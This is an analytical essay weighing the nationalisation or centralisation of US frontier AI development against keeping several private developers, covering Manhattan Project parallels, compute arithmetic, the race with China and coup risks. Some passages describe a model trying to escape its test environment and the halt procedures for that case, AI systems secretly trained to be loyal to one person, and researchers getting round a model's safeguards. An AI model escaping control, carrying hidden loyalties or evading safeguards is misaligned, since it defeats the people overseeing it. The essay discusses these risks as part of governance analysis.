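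The Energy Department leads the mission, which includes 15 federal agencies, industry, academia and the department's national laboratories, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI were among 24 companies at the first official meeting, according to Long's *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (2025). Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects by July 2026.

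That is about $18 million a project. By comparison, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) projects nearly $600 billion of AI-related investment in the United States in 2026. Genesis pays for hundreds of uses of AI, whereas a centralised project would concentrate on building one very capable system. Genesis also does not merge the developers, own their models or stop them from training new ones.

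Genesis could still make a later project easier to start, because the national laboratories have supercomputers, guarded sites and cleared staff, and they now work regularly with the developers. The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October is another possible starting point. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are to take part. But the force's job is to coordinate policy, and it has no laboratory.

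### How far the Manhattan Project is a model

The US Army took over the atomic bomb programme, known as the Manhattan Project, in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, or $35 billion in today's money. Companies such as DuPont built and ran many of the plants under contract, but only the government would pay for them. Projected American AI investment for 2026 alone is about 17 times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, so a lack of private funding no longer requires the state to take over.

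Aschenbrenner uses the history of the atomic bomb to argue that governments can ignore a technology for years and then move very fast. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but officials at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his experiments, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941.

A centralised AI project could keep going after its original justification had disappeared, as the Manhattan Project did. Its scientists thought they were racing Germany, but by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, but nearly everyone else carried on, and the United States used the bombs against Japan.

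Secrecy kept elected officials from supervising the Manhattan Project. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. To avoid a repeat, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the main officials of a state-run AI project.

### Ownership, orders, mergers and alliances

"Nationalisation" can mean several things, and some of them would leave the developers competing:

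| Form | How the state gains control | Would it merge the developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | It buys or takes part of each company | No |
| Golden share | It holds one special share with a veto over major decisions | No |
| Contract | It pays for the work and sets the terms | Only if it hires them as a group |
| Emergency law | It orders companies to accept contracts and directs supplies to them | Possibly, by leaving other projects short of chips |
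| Joint company | It pools staff and computers with developers and cloud companies | Yes |
| Allied partnership | Several governments and companies train models together | Eventually |

The Congressional Research Service reports that the U.S. government already has a golden share in U.S. Steel and an $8.9 billion investment in the chip maker Intel. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further by making certain AI companies transfer half their equity to a public fund. The fund would have voting rights and board seats, and would pay dividends to the public. The companies could still compete with each other.

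Emergency law could end competition between AI companies while leaving them in private hands. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how this might work under the Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February. Under the act, the president can require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and can control how essential supplies are distributed. If the president directed most of the advanced chips to the state-run project, nobody else could train a frontier model.

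She notes that lawyers dispute whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. He had not relied on the Defense Production Act, so the case doesn't settle the question, but it shows that judges can stop a seizure even in wartime. The Sanders bill would provide legal authority if it passed, but companies or shareholders could still challenge it as unconstitutional.

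*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the allied version, a US-led partnership of governments and companies. The partners would start with a pilot project, expand it if it worked, bring in the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Members would join mainly for access to advanced chips. Belfield thinks a joint project would be more legitimate and less threatening than a purely American one, and safer than leaving the work to large technology companies.

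The plan only works if chips are scarce and frontier training is easy to detect. Many steps in making AI chips have only 1 to 3 suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for each kind of equipment that nuclear exporters control. If developers learned to train frontier models on less hardware, or on computers scattered around the world, the partners could no longer keep others out. Belfield also expected frontier training to become too expensive for almost every company, but investors have kept funding it so far.

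Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also favours a coalition of democracies if there is a serious possibility that the first AGI project could become a world government. Members would have fixed shares of the votes, under an agreement with an end date. Non-member countries would receive large benefits and credible promises that the project would respect their sovereignty.

Allies have reason to doubt such promises. In 1943 Britain pooled its atomic research with the United States under the Quebec Agreement. Three years later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut the British off. In autumn 2026 the US government asked developers to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a milder case of the same problem. Partners would be safer if they kept control of something the project needed, as the Netherlands does with the machines that print the most advanced chips.

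### What pooled computers would buy

The first argument for centralising is speed. Suppose three equal American developers merge, so that the largest project has three times as much computing power as before. If each developer's computing power would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, then

time gained = log 3 ÷ log 4 ≈ 0.8 years

The merged project would start with as much computing power as each developer would have had on its own about nine and a half months later. Rosen and Covino estimate that China is seven to eight months behind, so if computing power were all that mattered, the merger would more than double the American lead.

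But the developers don't use all their chips for training. They also run experiments and answer customers' questions, and a project that took chips away from customers would lose the revenue that pays for the next data centre. Google mainly uses its own chips and others use Nvidia's, so engineers would have to adapt software before the teams could share machines. Slow links between distant data centres would also reduce the gain. The sum also leaves out the benefits of the three teams no longer repeating one another's experiments and being able to use one another's secret methods.

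The gain also comes only once. If the loss of competition slowed growth from fourfold to threefold a year, separate developers would have caught up with the merged project after

log 3 ÷ log (4 ÷ 3) ≈ 3.8 years

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives more bureaucracy and less innovation as reasons to expect a slowdown. It also warns that China might centralise in response. By the same formula, merging two equal Chinese developers would gain China half a year, leaving the United States only about three and a half months better off. Merging four would gain China a full year, and the American lead would shrink. China has fewer advanced chips to pool, but this doesn't change the result because the formula depends only on how the chips are divided.

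A larger lead would be useful mainly because it would give a country time to pause. A country that is 16 months ahead can stop for six months to check whether its model is safe, while one that is three months ahead can't. Speeding up early could therefore make a pause possible later. But a government that had merged its AI industry to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop.

### One target or several

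Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is almost enough to justify a government project. He expects Chinese intelligence to eventually make stealing the best model its top priority. He thinks no company could resist that without secret facilities, constant staff monitoring and help from the intelligence agencies. A single project would also leave fewer separate systems to defend.

Forethought replies that a single project would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. Some weaknesses also depend on the total number of people and buildings, which a merger may not reduce. The Manhattan Project had wartime security and isolated sites, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. A spy in a merged AI project could take every developer's best methods at once.

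Centralising would probably do more to prevent theft by criminals and small states than by China, which has the skill for a difficult theft and would have a stronger motive to attempt one. The government can also protect several companies without merging them. NSPM-11 already offers this kind of help to willing developers, though SL5 security is still years away. The argument for merging would be strong if the agencies had enough specialists to protect one developer properly but not four.

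### Racing at home and abroad

Competing developers have a commercial reason to release models before they finish checking them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for stopping, without the risk that another American developer would carry on.

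Merging AI developers into a single state-run project would not remove all the rivalry, since teams within the project could race one another. It would also remove some useful competition, because developers look for faults in their rivals' products and publish safety research to seem more responsible. Regulation could also restrain companies while leaving them separate, though governments have little experience of writing good rules for such a new danger.

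The larger problem is the race with China. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race generally assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China would have a strong reason to sabotage the American project or go to war once it saw that it was about to lose. Racing would also leave less time to learn how to control the system. And if the United States won with its system under control, whoever ran the project would hold more power than democratic institutions could easily restrain.

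Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is whether a government would rather win alone than have both sides hold back. The table scores the outcomes for the United States from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Only the United States races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
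| Only China races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores one point more than holding back, whatever China does. In the trust dilemma, holding back scores more if China holds back too. If the probability that China holds back is *p*, holding back scores 1 + 3*p* on average and racing scores 2 + *p*, so holding back is better if *p* is more than a half. The scores are invented, but they show why inspections matter, because a government that can check on its rival has better grounds for trusting it.

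Whether Katzke and Futerman are right depends on how dangerous it would be to win the race. An official who thinks engineers can control superintelligence, and who trusts the people in charge of it, will see winning alone as the best outcome and so face a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument also applies only to a race for a decisive advantage. A government that wanted better AI for ordinary military and economic reasons would have less to gain from racing, but it would also give its rival less reason to attack.

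China might sabotage American AI development even if it were split among several developers, but a single project that announced its aim of reaching AGI first would give China a clearer warning and an obvious target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a rival close to AI dominance, starting with hacking and, if that failed, attacking data centres. Norwegian commandos and American bombers did something similar during the Second World War, when they attacked the plant in Norway that supplied Germany with heavy water for its nuclear research. Forethought says China might also blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

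### One mistake and who would notice it

More projects mean more chances for one of them to build a system that escapes control. If three projects each had a 5% risk of this, and the risks were independent, the chance of it happening in at least one would be about 14%. A single project would be safer as long as its risk stayed below 14%.

It might not stay that low without competitors and outsiders to catch mistakes. Amazon's researchers, not Anthropic's, found the way round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. A secret project would have no competitors to test its models and no customers to complain, and university researchers would see none of its results. A false belief about how well the staff could control the system might go uncorrected until it caused a disaster.

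Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should centralise AI development, but proposes seven safety features for one that does. They include auditors, a team that studies rivals and prepares for diplomatic crises, research on verifying international agreements, limits on letting AI do AI research, and rules for stopping, which are the most detailed.

Suppose a junior engineer sees a model trying to break out of its test environment. She could order an immediate halt through a single designated colleague, who would not deal with the model and so could not fall under its influence. Within an hour she might have to justify the halt to the project's own auditors and risk team. If they found the threat credible, the matter would go within a few more hours to a senior official and a civilian board of technical experts. The board would decide whether training could resume. Similarly,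 any worker in Toyota's factories who suspects a fault can stop the production line.

The board would also vote at four points in a model's development: before the main training run, after it, before staff used the model, and before the model got access to more systems. At each point the engineers would have to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. The board could approve the next step only by a supermajority. US regulators similarly require nuclear reactor designers to show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

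AI engineers can't yet make such a case for systems much more capable than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses will likely be necessary. Pausing would conflict with the commission's goal of racing to AGI. Congress could give the board binding power, as she recommends, but the board would still have to use it against a president who believed China was close behind. A board with fixed terms and its own budget would be harder to overrule than CAISI was, though nobody has tested such a board under this kind of pressure.

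### Who would command it

Aschenbrenner's political argument is that no company executive should control a weapon this powerful. He calls it "an insane proposition" for the government to leave superintelligence to a start-up. Elected governments already control nuclear weapons, under laws, courts and military customs that have lasted for generations. By contrast, OpenAI's special board collapsed within days when it tried to dismiss the chief executive in 2023. Private development has its own coup risk, because the head of a company with a large lead might be able to overpower the state.

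One of the safeguards he cites is that generals can refuse illegal orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why advanced AI could weaken it. A would-be dictator has always needed many people, including soldiers, police and clerks, and enough of them can bring him down by refusing to help. If AI systems do their work, he no longer needs their consent. The paper describes three routes to a coup:

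- the systems openly obey the head of the institution instead of the law
- someone trains them to be secretly loyal to one person
- a small group has the only access to the most capable systems

A centralised project makes all three easier. It puts the best systems under one chain of command, leaves fewer independent experts to find a hidden loyalty, and removes the competitors whose products would let others defend themselves. Forethought adds that the project would also become more closely tied to the government, since a president can work closely with only so many companies. This is the main reason it concludes that centralising is probably harmful on balance, though it calls the question very uncertain.

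The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives this worry some support. Because Anthropic was a separate company, it could refuse to allow mass surveillance of Americans and then challenge the Pentagon's punishment in court. Researchers in a government project could resign or complain, but they could not withhold the model. But the Pentagon quickly found another supplier, so having several private developers would not much hinder a determined government either.

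A single project would also have little reason to sell its best systems widely, because no competitor would take its customers. That would leave hospitals, small firms and foreign countries with worse tools and give the project more power over them. Forethought suggests that the project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and could limit its own right to make money or lobby politicians. But the people in charge could reverse these policies, whereas a private developer has to share its technology to avoid bankruptcy.

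### Talk of nationalisation in 2026

Politicians and executives talked about public ownership of AI much more in 2026 than before, but most were concerned with money, not security. On 2 June, Sanders announced his bill to give the public a share of AI's profits. Three days later, Trump said his team would "look into" giving Americans a stake in AI companies, R&D World reported. By July, the White House had published no details, according to the Congressional Research Service.

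Trump's former adviser David Sacks objected that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in Chinese-style social control (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In September Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The administration seems unlikely to force developers to merge when it doesn't want to regulate them, though it did take two Anthropic models offline.

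In March, soon after Hegseth's threat to Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he felt the threat of nationalisation behind many of the questions people were asking him online, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Yet he had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials before Sanders announced his bill, Lichtenberg reports. By July OpenAI was reportedly proposing that the government own 5% of the company, according to Masnick (2026), who opposes the idea. A stake that small would give the state little control, but a company might reasonably hope that a government holding its shares would treat it favourably. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, told other executives that "we're going to be nationalized" if they kept boasting about replacing workers.

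Public ownership could also create a conflict of interest. A government with half the shares in every developer would profit from releases that its own security agencies might want to delay. It would also share the developers' losses. OpenAI has internally projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and Lichtenberg suggests that a stake in such a company looks more like a bailout than a wealth fund.

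A financial crash might therefore bring the developers under state control sooner than a security scare would. The takeover would then result from the companies' financial weakness rather than their models' growing power. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would welcome this, because they think public owners could align the models with democratic values instead of profit.

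### What each side needs to be true

Centralising would be the better choice if the government could secure or restrain one developer but not several, if China could not respond in kind, perhaps for lack of chips, and if someone could design limits on the project that still worked once it was powerful. Forethought lists all three points as ways it could be wrong, though it has seen no convincing design for such limits.

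The case for a single project also depends on whether dictatorship or catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is more likely. Forethought puts the chance of such a catastrophe below 10%, which it acknowledges is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought the chance was 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for a project that could stop development. But the project would have to actually stop, and if it raced China instead, it could increase both risks.

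Keeping several developers is better than merging them only if government can control them separately and none gets so far ahead that it has a monopoly anyway. In 2026, officials delayed or withdrew models from two companies within weeks, which suggests that government can control separate developers but is less reassuring about whether it would use that power fairly. To prevent a monopoly, Forethought suggests making the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. If effective computing power grew only fourfold a year, a tenfold gap would be about 1.7 years of progress. The gap would be shorter in practice because effective computing power also counts better methods. But selling weights to more companies would give spies more places to steal them.

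Some designs fall between one project and several. A central body could train and test each new model and then let private companies adapt and sell it. Or companies could keep training their own models but need that body's approval before building much more capable ones. The second design would be easier to reverse, because the companies would keep their staff and computers, and Congress could end the approval rule if officials abused it.

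Aschenbrenner thinks a government project will happen anyway, so it is better to start one early than in a panic. But rising costs don't by themselves lead to a single developer. If AI earns more than twice what a frontier model costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. In mid-2026, Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter, with annualized revenue of nearly $47 billion, while OpenAI, also at the frontier, was losing money. Investors may eventually refuse to fund several such companies, but they had not done so by December.
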